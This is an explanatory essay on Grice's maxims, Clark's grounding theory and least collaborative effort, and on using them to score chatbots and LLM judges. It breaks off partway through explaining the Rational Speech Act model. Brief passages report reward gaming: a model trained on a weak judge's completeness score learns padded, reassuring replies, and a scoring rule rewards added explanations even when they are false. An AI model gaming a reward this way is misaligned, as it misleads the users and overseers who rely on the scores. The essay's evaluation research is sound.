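# Grice's Maxims, Least Collaborative Effort and Grounding Theory as Measures of How AI Systems Converse

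## The three theories and what each says about conversation

Grice's maxims, grounding theory and the principle of least collaborative effort are accounts of how people understand one another in conversation. The British philosopher Paul Grice presented the maxims in lectures at Harvard in 1967. The psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues developed the other two in the 1980s from recordings of everyday talk and from laboratory tasks. Artificial intelligence researchers have since used these ideas to score chatbots, agents (AI systems that serve a user and may operate tools such as a booking system) and simulated users (language models that play the customer while developers test or train an agent). The meaning of these scores depends on what Grice and Clark claimed, and Grice claimed less than many of his readers have supposed.

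### Grice on saying and meaning

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, imagined two people discussing a friend who now works in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. Taken literally, the last remark means only that the friend has stayed out of prison, but it also suggests something more, perhaps that he is the kind of man who might be tempted to steal. Grice coined the word "implicature" for what speakers convey without saying it. He asked how hearers recover implicatures so easily when the conventional meaning of the words does not supply them.

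Grice began by observing that conversation has a purpose. Some exchanges have a definite purpose from the outset and others wander, but at any stage some remarks would be out of place. Participants therefore expect one another to follow what he called the cooperative principle, which is to make the contribution that "the accepted purpose or direction of the talk exchange" requires at that moment. The principle covers more specific expectations, the maxims, which he sorted into four groups with names borrowed from Kant. He gave each group a parallel from practical work because he wanted to show that talking is one kind of purposeful, rational behaviour.

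| Group | What a speaker should do | Grice's parallel outside talk |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more than that | A mechanic who needs four screws expects a helper to pass four, rather than two or six |
| Quality | Try to say what is true: assert nothing you believe false, and nothing for which you lack adequate evidence | A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt |
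| Relation | Be relevant | A cook who is mixing ingredients does not expect a good book, or even an oven cloth |
| Manner | Be clear: avoid obscurity, avoid ambiguity, keep it brief, keep it in order | A helper makes plain what he is contributing and gets on with it |

Grice had reservations about this scheme. He doubted whether the second Quantity maxim belonged in it, since giving too much information may merely waste time, and the demand for relevance might already rule it out. He stated the Relation maxim in two words and admitted that he found the questions behind it (what kinds of relevance there are, how they shift, how people legitimately change the subject) "exceedingly difficult". He thought Quality mattered more than the rest, since people judge a long-winded man more mildly than a liar, and perhaps the other maxims apply only once the hearer can take truthfulness for granted.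 A scorecard that gives the four categories equal weight therefore departs from his account. He also left the Manner list open, set aside maxims such as "be polite" as belonging to a different family, and conceded that he had written as if the purpose of talk were always the efficient exchange of information, which is too narrow.

A speaker can fail to fulfill a maxim in several ways. Grice uses "violate" to mean breaking a maxim quietly, so that the hearer doesn't notice and may be misled. A speaker can also opt out by openly declining to cooperate, as with "my lips are sealed". Sometimes two maxims clash. For example, a man planning a holiday in France with a companion asks where a friend of his lives, and the companion answers "somewhere in the South of France". The man needs a more specific answer, but the companion doesn't know the town, and naming one would break the maxim about evidence.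 The man can infer from the vague answer that his companion doesn't know the town.

Flouting is the case that interested Grice most. The speaker breaks a maxim so blatantly that the hearer is bound to notice, and counts on the hearer to ask why. Grice's best-known example is a teacher's letter of recommendation for a pupil who wants a philosophy job. The letter states that the pupil's command of English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly, and then it ends. A reader on the hiring committee can reason as follows:

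1. The letter contains much less than a committee needs to know, so on its face the writer has broken the first maxim of Quantity.
2. He isn't opting out. If he had wanted to be uncooperative, he need not have written at all.
3. He isn't ignorant either, because the candidate is his own pupil, and he knows that the committee wants more.
4. So he must wish to convey something that he is reluctant to put on paper.
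5. That supposition makes sense only if he thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy.
6. He can see that the committee is able to work this out, and he has done nothing to prevent it. That, then, is what he means.

For Grice, an implicature counts as conversational only if the hearer could work it out by argument, even if they in fact grasp it intuitively. The argument draws on the conventional meaning of the words, the Cooperative Principle and its maxims, the context, and background knowledge. It also assumes that both parties have all of this available and know that they do.

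A speaker can imply something without breaking any maxim. When a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner, the driver gathers that it may well be open, since otherwise the remark would be irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) uses a version of this case to show another feature of implicatures, which is that the speaker can cancel them. If the passer-by adds "but I don't know whether it is open", he withdraws the suggestion without contradicting himself, which he could not do with something his sentence strictly entailed.

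Flouting makes it hard to check transcripts against the maxims, because a speaker who flouts a maxim breaks it in what they literally say but still follows it in what they mean. Someone who reads only the literal words will mark the teacher's letter as not informative enough and every ironic remark as false.

### Cooperation without goodwill

Davies (2000), in *Grice's Cooperative Principle*, collected cases in which linguists and designers of dialogue systems confused Grice's technical sense of "cooperative" with the everyday one, and so took a cooperative speaker to be someone helpful, explicit and considerate who heads off misunderstandings. Davies calls this confusion "cooperation drift" and illustrates the difference with an exchange from a real departmental party. A member of an English department asks a new colleague, a poet who has come to teach creative writing, what sort of poetry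 the poet writes. The poet replies aggressively, "Name me six poets." The reply is unhelpful, but it clearly means that the question isn't worth answering because the person asking knows nothing about poetry. The hearer works this out as Grice described, by assuming that an apparently irrelevant reply has a point and looking for it.

Davies argues that, if anything, the principle allows speakers to make life harder for their hearers. Because I can rely on you to look for a sensible meaning, I can leave things out, speak figuratively and let you work out what I mean. On this reading, rationality is central to the theory. Grice discusses reason and rational action throughout his other writings but hardly uses the word "cooperation" in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees, and quotes Grice's later remark that he had been tracking the rationality or irrationality of conversational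 conduct rather than "conversational adequacy" in general. It says that in the cases he analysed, the parties are communicating to reach a shared goal and both know that they are.

*The Grice Is Right* (Berstler, 2025) uses two conversations to illustrate the difficulty that Grice's explanation faces when speaker and hearer don't share a cooperative goal. In the first, a cryptocurrency mogul's own lawyer asks him whether he has ever had a bank account in Hong Kong. He says, "My company had one there for about six months," and she takes him to mean that he had no personal account. Grice's explanation works here, because the two are pooling what they know and a cooperative client would answer the question. In the second, an investigative journalist asks him the same sort of question about Switzerland, where she knows he is hiding money. He gives the same sort of answer, and she also takes him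 to mean "no". But she has no reason to think that he is cooperating in giving her information, so a belief in his cooperation can't be what led her to the implicature. Berstler therefore proposes the weaker assumption that speakers aim to appear to aim at a cooperative exchange of information, and that hearers interpret them accordingly.

The amendment seems right, and it matters in practice. Grice's original version is adequate for most customer service, where both parties want the parcel to arrive. But if a company would rather not mention that a refund is available, its representative can appear fully cooperative while the customer wrongly concludes that there is no refund.

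### Common ground, and how people add to it

In Grice's theory, the hearer receives a complete utterance and works out alone what the speaker meant. *Logic and Conversation* contains almost nothing on what happens if he gets it wrong, which Davies counts among the main obstacles to applying the theory to real dialogue. Clark and his colleagues started from this problem.

Their basic notion is common ground. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines it as everything that the members of a group know, believe, perceive or assume and also take one another to share. Suppose Ken and Maggy each expect to meet at the British Museum at noon. If each keeps that expectation private, neither can count on the other to turn up. Ken must also believe that Maggy expects to meet, that she believes he expects to, and so on, and Maggy must believe the same about Ken. Four levels of this come to 30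 separate propositions for two people and 120 for three, which is more than anyone thinks through when arranging to meet. The philosopher David Lewis offered a finite alternative, in which the two have a shared basis for their beliefs, such as having agreed on the time and place aloud. That agreement gives each of them evidence of the plan and evidence that the other heard it.

Common ground can be personal, based on experiences people have shared, or communal, based on membership of a group such as dentists or San Franciscans. The encyclopedia treats chatbots as nonstandard partners because they have no biography and belong to no community beyond that of English speakers. It suggests that people talk to them by pretending they are real agents of an unusual kind. An AI agent with access to a customer's order history has at least a limited substitute for shared experience.

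In grounding theory, a remark enters common ground once the listener has understood it and shown the speaker that she has. Clark and Schaefer (1989) found in *Contributing to Discourse* that most theories of discourse assumed the speaker only had to utter the right sentence, at least if nobody objected. Recorded conversations don't fit that assumption. In one example that Clark and Brennan (1991) discuss in *Grounding in Communication*, Alan asks Barbara, "do you and your husband have a car?", stumbling a little on the last word. Barbara says "Have a car?" and Alan says "Yeah" before she answers "no". Alan uttered his question at the start, but he didn't succeed in asking it until Barbara understood what he wanted to know and let him see that she did.

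On this account, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence that they believe they have understood it, and the first person registers that evidence. The listener may not have noticed that anyone spoke, may have noticed without hearing the words, may have heard the words without grasping what the speaker meant, or may have understood. Barbara repeated only the end of the question because she had understood the beginning but had apparently heard the end without understanding it. Clark calls the whole process grounding.

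Clark and Schaefer listed five kinds of evidence that a listener can give, running roughly from weak to strong:

- continued attention, such as an unbroken gaze;
- starting on the relevant next contribution, for instance by answering the question;
- an acknowledgement, such as a nod or "uh huh";
- a demonstration of what one has understood, such as a paraphrase;
- a display, which repeats the speaker's words verbatim.

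Placing repetition at the top of the order is open to question. Repeating "F six two" proves that you caught a library number, but for anything more complicated a paraphrase is surely better evidence of understanding, since repetition requires only hearing the words. This objection is stronger for a language model, which can easily reproduce any string of text.

The scheme also seems to lead to an infinite regress. If "uh huh" is itself an utterance, someone ought to accept it, then accept that acceptance, and so on. Clark and Schaefer's solution is that each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the one before. For example, a caller reads out "F six two", the partner repeats it, the caller says "yes", and the partner says "thanks very much" and moves on. The exchange stops there because moving on needs no separate reply. Traum, who has worked on computational versions of the model, hypothesized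 instead that an utterance that only responds to an earlier one needs no acknowledgement. He also noted that the frequency of acknowledgements varies widely with the medium, so counts from telephone calls may not apply to typed chat.

People seek enough evidence of understanding to meet the grounding criterion, which Clark and Brennan state as a mutual belief that the listeners have understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". They don't seek certainty, which grounding never yields. A nod is enough for gossip, but callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number they were given verbatim more than 70 per cent of the time, because one wrong digit would have made the call useless. Two people in the same conversation can even apply different criteria. A father explaining a machine to his five-year-old, for example, may go on checking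 long after the child is satisfied. The medium matters too, since an "okay" that can be said on the telephone without disrupting the speaker can become an interruption when both people are typing.

Clark and his colleagues distinguish evidence of understanding from understanding itself. A listener who lets the conversation go on signals that he believes he has understood. He may be mistaken, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) observe in *Referring as a collaborative process*, or he may be pretending. Clark and Schaefer give an example of an honest mistake. One speaker asks who evaluates a property and is told that the building society's surveyor does. This looks like a good answer until the first speaker says no, he meant who decides the price it will go on the market for. Before that correction, neither the speakers nor an onlooker could have known that anything was wrong.

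### Least collaborative effort

People do not like to work harder than they must, and theorists of language had long taken this into account. In the older version of this idea, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs trace through several decades of psychology, speakers try to produce the shortest phrase that will let the listener identify the thing they are referring to. The speaker composes the phrase, the listener interprets it, and a competent speaker gets it right the first time.

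Real speakers often don't try to compose a perfect phrase. They begin with "what's-his-name" and then supply "Micky Cohn". They halt before a noun and let somebody else find it, as when one man said "That tree has, uh, uh" and his partner supplied "tentworms". Or they offer a description with a rising tone, which invites the listener to say whether it will do. If speakers were minimising effort in the older sense, these would all be lapses, but Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs saw reasons for them. A speaker may lack the time to compose a perfect phrase, the phrase may be too complicated to take in all at once, or the speaker may not know what the listener will recognise. In each case, it can take less effort to offer something imperfect and let the two of them fix it together.

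Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed the principle of least collaborative effort, which says that participants try to minimise the total work they both do, from the moment one of them begins a contribution until both have accepted it. Extra effort by the speaker at the start may reduce that total by preventing questions and corrections later. The principle also explains why speakers prefer to correct their own slips, since doing so at once saves the partner a turn and the speaker a reply. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs supported it mainly with an experiment in which pairs of students matched abstract figures across a screen.

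Scholars disagree about whether Grice held the older view. Clark and Brennan say he did, citing his maxims of Quantity and his advice to be brief, and conclude that he expected flawless utterances. Davies objects that this treats the maxims as rules that a speaker either keeps or breaks, when they are principles that people follow more or less closely. For example, people shown a white bird, a black bird and a white cup typically call the cup "the white cup", although "the cup" would be enough. Davies doubts that this conflicts with Grice, since colour stands out in that set and may even help the listener find the cup. Davies's reading of Grice is the better one, especially since Grice himself was unsure about the maxim against saying too much. But Clark's main point, that an account covering only the utterance leaves out the effort that follows it, doesn't depend on Grice being wrong.

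### One exchange under each theory

The accounts fit together fairly well because they deal with different parts of the same event. Grice describes what a hearer may assume about a contribution, and how much more than its literal content she can infer from it on that assumption. Clark describes how she and the speaker make sure that she understood it, and how much effort they jointly put into doing so. The accounts also overlap, since the shared information that Grice's hearer needs for her reasoning is what Clark calls common ground.

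An invented exchange illustrates what an observer would look for under each theory. On a Wednesday, a customer writes to a shop's chat service, "My kettle came cracked. Can you get me another by Friday?" The shop's agent replies, "Replacements take three working days." The customer asks, "So Monday?" The agent answers, "Yes, Monday. To your home address?" The customer writes, "No, my office, same as last time." The agent replies, "14 Mill Street. It's booked," and the customer answers, "Perfect, thanks."

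An observer applying Grice's maxims would judge each contribution against the purpose of the exchange, which is to get a sound kettle to the customer. The observer would check whether replacements do take three working days, whether the agent has grounds for saying so, and whether the reply gives enough information. The reply never states that Friday is impossible, so the customer has to infer it by assuming that the remark about working days bears on her question. An observer who marked the reply as irrelevant because it contains neither "yes" nor "no" would miss this implicature, but could arguably mark it as giving slightly too little information.

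An observer looking for grounding would pay less attention to the agent's sentence than to how the customer responds to it. When she asks "So Monday?", she shows how she understood the reply and asks for confirmation, which the agent gives with "Yes, Monday". Her "Same as last time" relies on common ground, and works only if the agent has the earlier order and she can assume it does. When the agent writes out "14 Mill Street", it shows which address it thinks she means, so she can object before the parcel leaves. A bare "okay" would have been weaker evidence of understanding, and probably too weak for an address. The observer could count these moves and ask whether each matched what was at stake.

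The third observer would add up the work. The exchange takes 38 words and seven turns, with 22 of the words from the customer and 16 from the agent. Suppose the agent had instead replied to the first message, "A replacement ordered today would reach you on Monday, not Friday. Should it go to your home or to your office at 14 Mill Street?" The customer could then have written "Office, thanks" and the agent "Booked." That makes 39 words in four turns, with 13 of the words from the customer and 26 from the agent. The first version is better if only the agent's effort counts. The two are almost equal in total words, but the second takes three fewer turns. Clark and Brennan hold that every extra turn adds to the joint effort, which favours the longer reply, but the principle does not specify how many words a turn is worth.

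### Explaining talk and marking it

An observer applying any one of these theories cannot yet say that the exchange was good. Grice was describing, at a basic level, what people do, but he phrased his maxims as commands, which makes them look like a code of conduct. He never claimed that following the cooperative principle would improve a conversation. Davies's main example is work from 1996 by Bernsen, Dybkjær and Dybkjær, who were designing a spoken dialogue system that broke down whenever users asked it questions. They wanted the system to be so explicit that nobody would need to ask, and they took the maxims to serve the same end. Davies replies that what seems explicit to a speaker may not be explicit to the hearer, and that a speaker who flouts a maxim is far from explicit yet still falls under the cooperative principle. Davies allows that the designers openly borrowed only what was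 useful to them.

Grice wanted to do more than describe how people talk. He thought it true but dull that people learn these habits in childhood and keep them, and he wanted to show that following the maxims is reasonable and that people should not abandon them. For a while he thought of conversation as a kind of contract, like the understanding between two people mending a car together that neither will walk off halfway. He gave that up because it fit quarrels and letters badly. He then argued, tentatively, that anyone who cares about the goals of communication, such as giving and receiving information or influencing others, has an interest in talk that broadly respects the Cooperative Principle. He was not certain he could establish even this. If he could, whether people should follow the maxims would still depend on what they want from the exchange, so his argument would not justify a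 scorer's decision to fix that purpose for them.

Clark's claims are more plainly empirical. Clark and Schaefer offered their model as an account of most of the successful talk in a large collection of recorded British conversations, and least collaborative effort is a hypothesis about what people try to do. Neither implies that a conversation is better if it has more acknowledgements or is shorter. A conversation can also be short because two people misunderstood each other without noticing. An evaluator who wants to score grounding and effort has to decide how much certainty the task demands, whose effort counts, and in what units to measure it. These decisions can determine whether the same line counts for or against an agent. For example, a shop that wants its customers to ask few questions will count a customer's "So Monday?" against its agent, even though the question made sure that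 both of them had the same day in mind.

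## Scoring conversations against Grice's maxims

To score a conversation against the maxims, an evaluator first decides whether to rate single replies or the whole dialogue. She then writes a question for each maxim, such as "Does this reply give the customer as much information as she needs, and no more?" Human raters answer the questions, or a language model does so in their place (a model judge). The evaluator then combines the answers, usually by calculating the share of replies that break each maxim. She also has several raters mark the same sample to see how closely they agree.

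The result depends partly on whether the rater scores each reply separately or the dialogue as a whole. In the cracked-kettle exchange, a rater scoring each reply may mark down "Replacements take three working days" under Quantity, while one scoring the whole dialogue may find nothing wrong because the customer had her delivery day two messages later.

### From questionnaires to new maxims

Researchers had no agreed standard for evaluating chatbots when Jwalapuram (2017), in *Evaluating Dialogs based on Grice's Maxims*, collected dialogues from popular chatbots and asked people to judge them on each maxim. The survey was meant to find out whether such judgements correlate and could serve as a metric. Krause and Vossen (2024), in *The Gricean Maxims in NLP*, reviewed 78 papers from 1990 to 2024 that used the maxims in language technology. In several, people rated dialogues by maxim, and in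 others, researchers used the maxims to classify a system's errors.

Amazon researchers tried the approach on the company's voice assistant, Alexa. For *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (2021), Panfili, Duman and colleagues brought 23 people who already used Alexa at home into a Seattle laboratory in autumn 2019 and recorded 2,279 exchanges. The participants rated 1,913 of them from one (worst) to five. The researchers then went through the exchanges and tagged possible violations of the maxims.

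| Maxim | Violations tagged | Users' mean rating of those exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance (Grice's Relation) | 471 | 2.86 |
| Quantity | 135 | 4.15 |
| Manner | 109 | 3.56 |
| Quality | 7 | 4.71 |

Relevance violations were the most common and annoyed people most. One participant asked what name she had given her thermostat, and Alexa gave the temperature. A reply like this can come from misheard speech or from almost any later step in the software, so developers can learn what went wrong for the user by counting violations, but not which component to fix.

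The high rating for Quality violations is based on only seven cases, but it points to a weakness in asking users for ratings. One participant, who did not know that Mordor is fictional, asked for the weather there. Alexa misheard and reported the weather in Vidor, Texas, and the participant rated the answer a five. Users can't mark down an answer they don't know is wrong, so satisfaction ratings will tend to miss violations of this kind.

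The researchers and the users disagreed about Quantity, because users minded getting too little information but hardly noticed getting too much. When Alexa read out the whole first paragraph of a Wikipedia article on astronomy, the researchers thought this was too much by the standards of human conversation, but the user gave it a five. A participant who asked about different kinds of bananas and heard about only one kind gave the answer a two.

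Some complaints fit none of the four groups. Alexa interrupted a participant who was still setting a timer, and added unrequested tips to a weather report. Panfili and colleagues therefore proposed a maxim of Priority, under which humans take precedence over AI in conversation. They offer it as a hypothesis, and some participants didn't mind the tips. Priority concerns who may speak and when, so a scorer who sees only the text of a reply can't apply it.

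*Language Models in Dialogue* (Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the maxims as requirements for good replies and adds two more. Benevolence means that a reply neither causes harm nor goes along with a harmful request. Transparency requires the speaker to be open about the limits of what it knows, can do and is willing to discuss. Miehling and colleagues trace the need for transparency partly to training. When Google was tuning its LaMDA model, human labellers often gave negative feedback to "I don't know" as an answer to "What is your favorite island in the world?", although a language model has no favourite island in the way a person does.

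Grice left politeness out of his maxims and treated an open refusal to talk as opting out of cooperation, whereas Miehling and colleagues count such a refusal as good conduct. Their list is therefore more a standard for assistants than an account of how hearers work out what speakers mean. They don't expect a good conversation to satisfy every item on it.

### A yes-or-no label for each maxim

Researchers can use a model judge to score far more replies than people could read. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) collected about 376,000 questions from country-themed Reddit communities and had Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B, all small models by 2026 standards, answer every one. Llama 3.1 8B was also the judge. It read each of the roughly 1.1 million replies once per maxim and labelled the reply as adhering to the maxim or violating it.

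A yes-or-no label loses information. In the Quantity prompt, the judge chooses between too little, the right amount and too much, but the final label records only whether the reply adhered to the maxim. A developer whose model fails can't tell from the score whether to lengthen its answers or shorten them. Krause and Vossen had already warned that binary versions of Grice's maxims may not capture the maxims' intended scope.

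Pawar and colleagues keep Quantity, Relation and Manner fairly close to Grice's versions, but they define Quality as whether a reply "appears stylistically genuine and reliable" and state that their maxims do not assess factual correctness. That suits their material, since many of the questions have no single right answer. But in the judge's prompt, they quote Grice's rule against saying what you believe to be false, then tell the judge to pass a reply if it provides explanations and fail it if it guesses or states facts without explaining them.

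In this invented example, the two definitions of Quality lead to opposite verdicts. Someone asks, "Can I descale my kettle with vinegar?" and a model answers, "Yes. Vinegar is alkaline, so it dissolves the acidic limescale. Boil equal parts vinegar and water, leave it for an hour, then rinse twice." The reply gives enough information, keeps to the question and is easy to follow, so it passes Quantity, Relation and Manner under both sets of definitions. However, its chemistry is backwards, because vinegar is acidic and limescale is alkaline. It fails Grice's Quality because it makes a false claim for which nobody has adequate evidence, but it passes Quality as the judge's prompt defines it because it contains an explanation.

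Leaving out the second sentence would have reversed both verdicts. The reply would have satisfied Grice's maxims, because the remaining advice is sound, but it would have failed this measure, because it would have stated facts without explaining them. A developer who trained a model to do well on this measure would be rewarding it for adding reasons, whether or not they are true.

Pawar and colleagues checked the judge by showing two people 150 replies with the judge's labels and asking whether each label was correct. This is an easier test than having them label the replies from scratch, because people may lean towards the answer in front of them. The two accepted 94 and 92 per cent of the labels for Quality, 71 and 82 per cent for Quantity, 71 and 84 per cent for Manner, and 51 and 73 per cent for Relation. They must have disagreed with each other about at least a fifth of the Relation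 labels, so the judge's mistakes can't be the only reason for the low acceptance rates there.

The judge found that the models mostly passed Quality but tended to be wordy, and that Gemma followed the maxims best overall. Favouritism can't explain Gemma's lead because the judge was Llama, though it could have affected Llama's own results. In a trial with Gemma as the judge, its labels matched Llama's 73 per cent of the time. The ranking on Relation is the least reliable, and Pawar and colleagues advise treating those results as coarse.

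### Recognising a violation and avoiding one

These audits score the replies a model writes. A model could recognize bad replies and still write them, so researchers test recognition separately. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) takes its method from child psychology. In 1996, Surian and colleagues played children recorded conversations between three puppets. One puppet asked a question, the other two answered, and the child had to say which had given the silly answer. When asked "How do you prefer your tea?", one puppet might say "With milk" and the other "In a cup."

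The original test had 25 conversations. Askari and colleagues used GPT-4 to write more in the same style and corrected them by hand, bringing the total to 2,250. Two fifths of the items tested Quantity, split evenly between being informative and avoiding redundancy, and the rest tested Quality, Relation and politeness. None tested Manner. They tested BabyLMs, small models trained on no more text than a child might plausibly encounter, and OLMo-1B, which was trained on three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

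The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to each answer, given the question, rather than asking the model which answer was silly. They added up the logarithms of the probabilities of the answer's tokens and divided by the answer's length, so that long answers would not be at a disadvantage. A model scored a point when this figure was higher for the cooperative answer. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

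| | Be informative | Avoid redundancy | Quality | Relation | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLMs, up to 10 million words (average) | 48% | 47% | 69% | 61% | 63% |
| BabyLMs, up to 100 million words (average) | 58% | 59% | 74% | 70% | 64% |
| OLMo-1B | 76% | 83% | 83% | 84% | 67% |
| Children aged about six to seven | 58% | 78% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

More training text improved the models' scores, most of all on Quantity, where the smallest models did no better than guessing. OLMo-1B beat the children on both parts of Quantity but scored below them on the other maxims. This comparison is rough because there were only eight children and five conversations per maxim, so each of the children's scores is based on 40 answers. The Quality scores also overstate the models' ability. One item sets "I live in London" against "I live on the moon", and a model can prefer the first because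 people write it more often.

The children and the models also did different tasks. A child who picks out the silly puppet is judging an answer, whereas a model that assigns "With milk" a higher probability has only been shown to be more likely to produce that answer than the alternative. A model that chooses correctly between two answers also may not compose a good one itself. Askari and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Chinese dialogues by Yue and colleagues, in which most models could pick the implied meaning from a list but failed to express it in their own words.

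A model judge must also identify which maxim a reply breaks. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) used language models to build simulations of human interpretation. Some components proposed what a speaker might mean, and others made judgements, including whether the speaker had violated a maxim. The proposals were good, but the judging components did better with intuitive questions than with questions framed in theoretical terms. This suggests that giving a model Grice's definitions and asking it to apply them may not work well.

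### How closely model judges track people

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (January 2026), Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman trained a small model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. They wanted a judge to compare the model's line with the one a person had written, and drew four criteria from Grice's work: intentionality, style, similarity of meaning, and completeness of information. Before using any of these criteria, they compared the judges' scores with human annotations on 50 samples.

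The strongest judge tested, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with the human scores at only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style, even after extensive work on the prompts. (A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) At 0.34, the judge's scores account for about 12 per cent of the variation in the human scores. With 50 samples, that estimate is also imprecise, and by the usual approximation the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.57. The judge's correlations with the human scores were higher for similarity of meaning and completeness, at above 0.5.

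Judges look far more reliable when the label is concrete. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a judge classified how models refuse requests. It agreed with human labels at a kappa of about 0.86, both on what the model did with the request and on the reason the model gave. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge decided whether a reply committed a specific violation from a rubric. It agreed with six annotators 86.7 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, which is about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

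The figures 0.86 and 0.34 aren't directly comparable because these studies used different judges, texts and statistics. Still, the difference makes sense, because a rater can see from the words whether a reply contains an apology but has to infer what somebody was trying to do to score intentionality. The refusal judge reached a kappa of 0.93 on apologies.

The refusal study also shows why raw agreement can mislead. The judge and humans agreed 96 per cent of the time on whether a refusal opened with an explanation, yet kappa was only 0.55. When nearly all items deserve the same label, a judge can agree with people most of the time by giving that label to everything. This may also explain why Pawar and colleagues' annotators accepted so many of the Quality labels. Pawar and colleagues reported accuracy because their labels were too lopsided for kappa to be reliable, but lopsided labels also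 inflate accuracy.

Even the better criteria failed when Gandhi and colleagues used them as a training target. They rewarded their model for similarity of meaning and completeness, as scored by a small judge, Qwen 2.5 3B. The scores climbed throughout training, but the model assigned less and less probability to the lines people had written. Its own lines never won a blind comparison against the human ones, whereas the untrained model's had won 36.5 per cent of the time. The reward for completeness had led the model to violate Quantity with long, over-accommodating replies full of needless reassurance. Such replies were less effective with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, so the weak judge was part of the problem.

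### Vagueness, purpose, flouting and intention

Some critics think the maxims are too vague for any judge to score conversations against them well. Krause and Vossen cite Chen and van Deemter's complaint that researchers invoke Grice without saying what "required" means. The maxims also overlap. Pawar and colleagues told their annotators that a reply should not include unnecessary details (Quantity), should not go beyond what the question asks (Relation) and should be concise (Manner). One superfluous paragraph can therefore make a reply fail all three, and anyone who averages the scores for the four maxims will count the same fault three times.

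Tighter definitions of the maxims help, but concerns about harm can still distort a model's judgments of relevance. Miehling and colleagues split their six maxims into 13 requirements and had three models from 2023 and 2024 apply 12 of them to 1,000 conversations, 50 of which people had labelled by hand. In one conversation, a user asked which wires to cut to "mess with the engine" of a car, and the assistant explained. The reply was on topic, but Llama 3 70B marked it as straying from the topic on the ground that the assistant should have voiced concern about the user's intent. Evaluators can only detect such errors by reading the judge's explanations and checking its labels against people's.

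Scoring is also difficult because the right amount of information depends on what the exchange is for. Miehling and colleagues accept that context has to settle what counts as sufficient. In a task, the evaluator can write the purpose into the question. For the kettle, she can ask whether the customer now knows when and where the replacement will arrive. Casual talk is harder because its goals are less explicit, as Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022) observe in *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*. Someone who posts about a quarrel with a sister may want advice, sympathy or a good argument, and an evaluator who picks one of these has already decided much of the score. Expectations also vary between cultures. Pawar and colleagues regard the maxims as calibrated to Western norms, so indirectness that is polite elsewhere may look like a fault. They therefore rank models only within each country.

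A judge may also mistake a flout for a failure. Pawar and colleagues say that their maxims do not extend directly to humour or sarcasm. Askari and colleagues concede that "My best friend is Peter. He wears clothes" would be a good answer if the other people present were naked. They reply that adults who took a Japanese version of the puppet test, with no extra context, could identify the uncooperative answers and explain their choice. That is a fair defence for short, isolated items, where hearers have no reason to look for a further meaning, but it doesn't cover long conversations that give them such a reason.

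An evaluator could instead have the judge work out what a reply conveys before deciding whether that is enough. Strong models may be able to do this, since Askari and colleagues report that GPT-4 matched people at interpreting implied meanings in Yue's study. But a judge that looks too hard for implied meanings could excuse any irrelevant answer as a hint. For example, if someone asks Alexa for the name of a thermostat and it gives the temperature, the judge could wrongly treat that answer as a hint.

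Calling a reply a flout implies that whatever produced it had an intention, and it is doubtful that a language model has any. Panfili and colleagues grant that Alexa has no free will to follow a maxim, but answer that users treat it as if it did, saying things like "She tried." This is enough to justify much of the scoring. If a customer takes "Replacements take three working days" to mean that she can't get one by Friday, when she can, the reply has misled her whether or not the agent meant anything by it. Scores for Quantity, Relation and Manner can be read as measures of what a person can get from a reply.

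Quality is harder to score because Grice's first rule under it concerns what the speaker believes. Miehling and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, which is agreement with the facts, from honesty, which is agreement with what the speaker knows. They require both, and point to research that tries to read something like a belief from a model's internal state, but they left honesty out of their own experiment because it was too complex to evaluate. Someone with only a transcript can check whether a reply is true and whether the evidence supports it, but would need evidence from inside the model to show that a false reply was also dishonest.

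## Defining a cooperative utterance formally and testing it on task success

A rater who scores replies against the maxims has to decide how much information was enough and whether the wording was clear. Some researchers avoid these judgements by looking at what an utterance lets the hearer do. If a speaker wants you to pick up a particular block and her words lead you to it, she has said enough, whatever a rater thinks of her phrasing. Fried and colleagues note that the maxims' vagueness and overlap, which trouble raters, also hampered programmers who tried to implement them directly. Other researchers therefore build models of speakers and listeners who reason about each other, and maxim-like behaviour follows from that reasoning.

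### Speakers and listeners who reason about each other

The best-known of these is the Rational Speech Act model, which Frank and Goodman published in 2012. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, explain it with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one object in mind and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The model has three layers (∝ means "in proportion to"):

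1. The literal listener, L0, uses only the meanings of words. On hearing "blue", she gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 0.5 each.
2. The speaker, S, prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right object at little cost: S(word | object) ∝ exp(α × (log L0(object | word) − cost(word))). The number α sets how strongly she favours the best word. If α is 1 and all words cost the same, she chooses each word in proportion to its chance of working. For the blue circle, "circle" always works and "blue" works half the time, so she says "circle" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" each work half the time, so she says each with probability 1/2.
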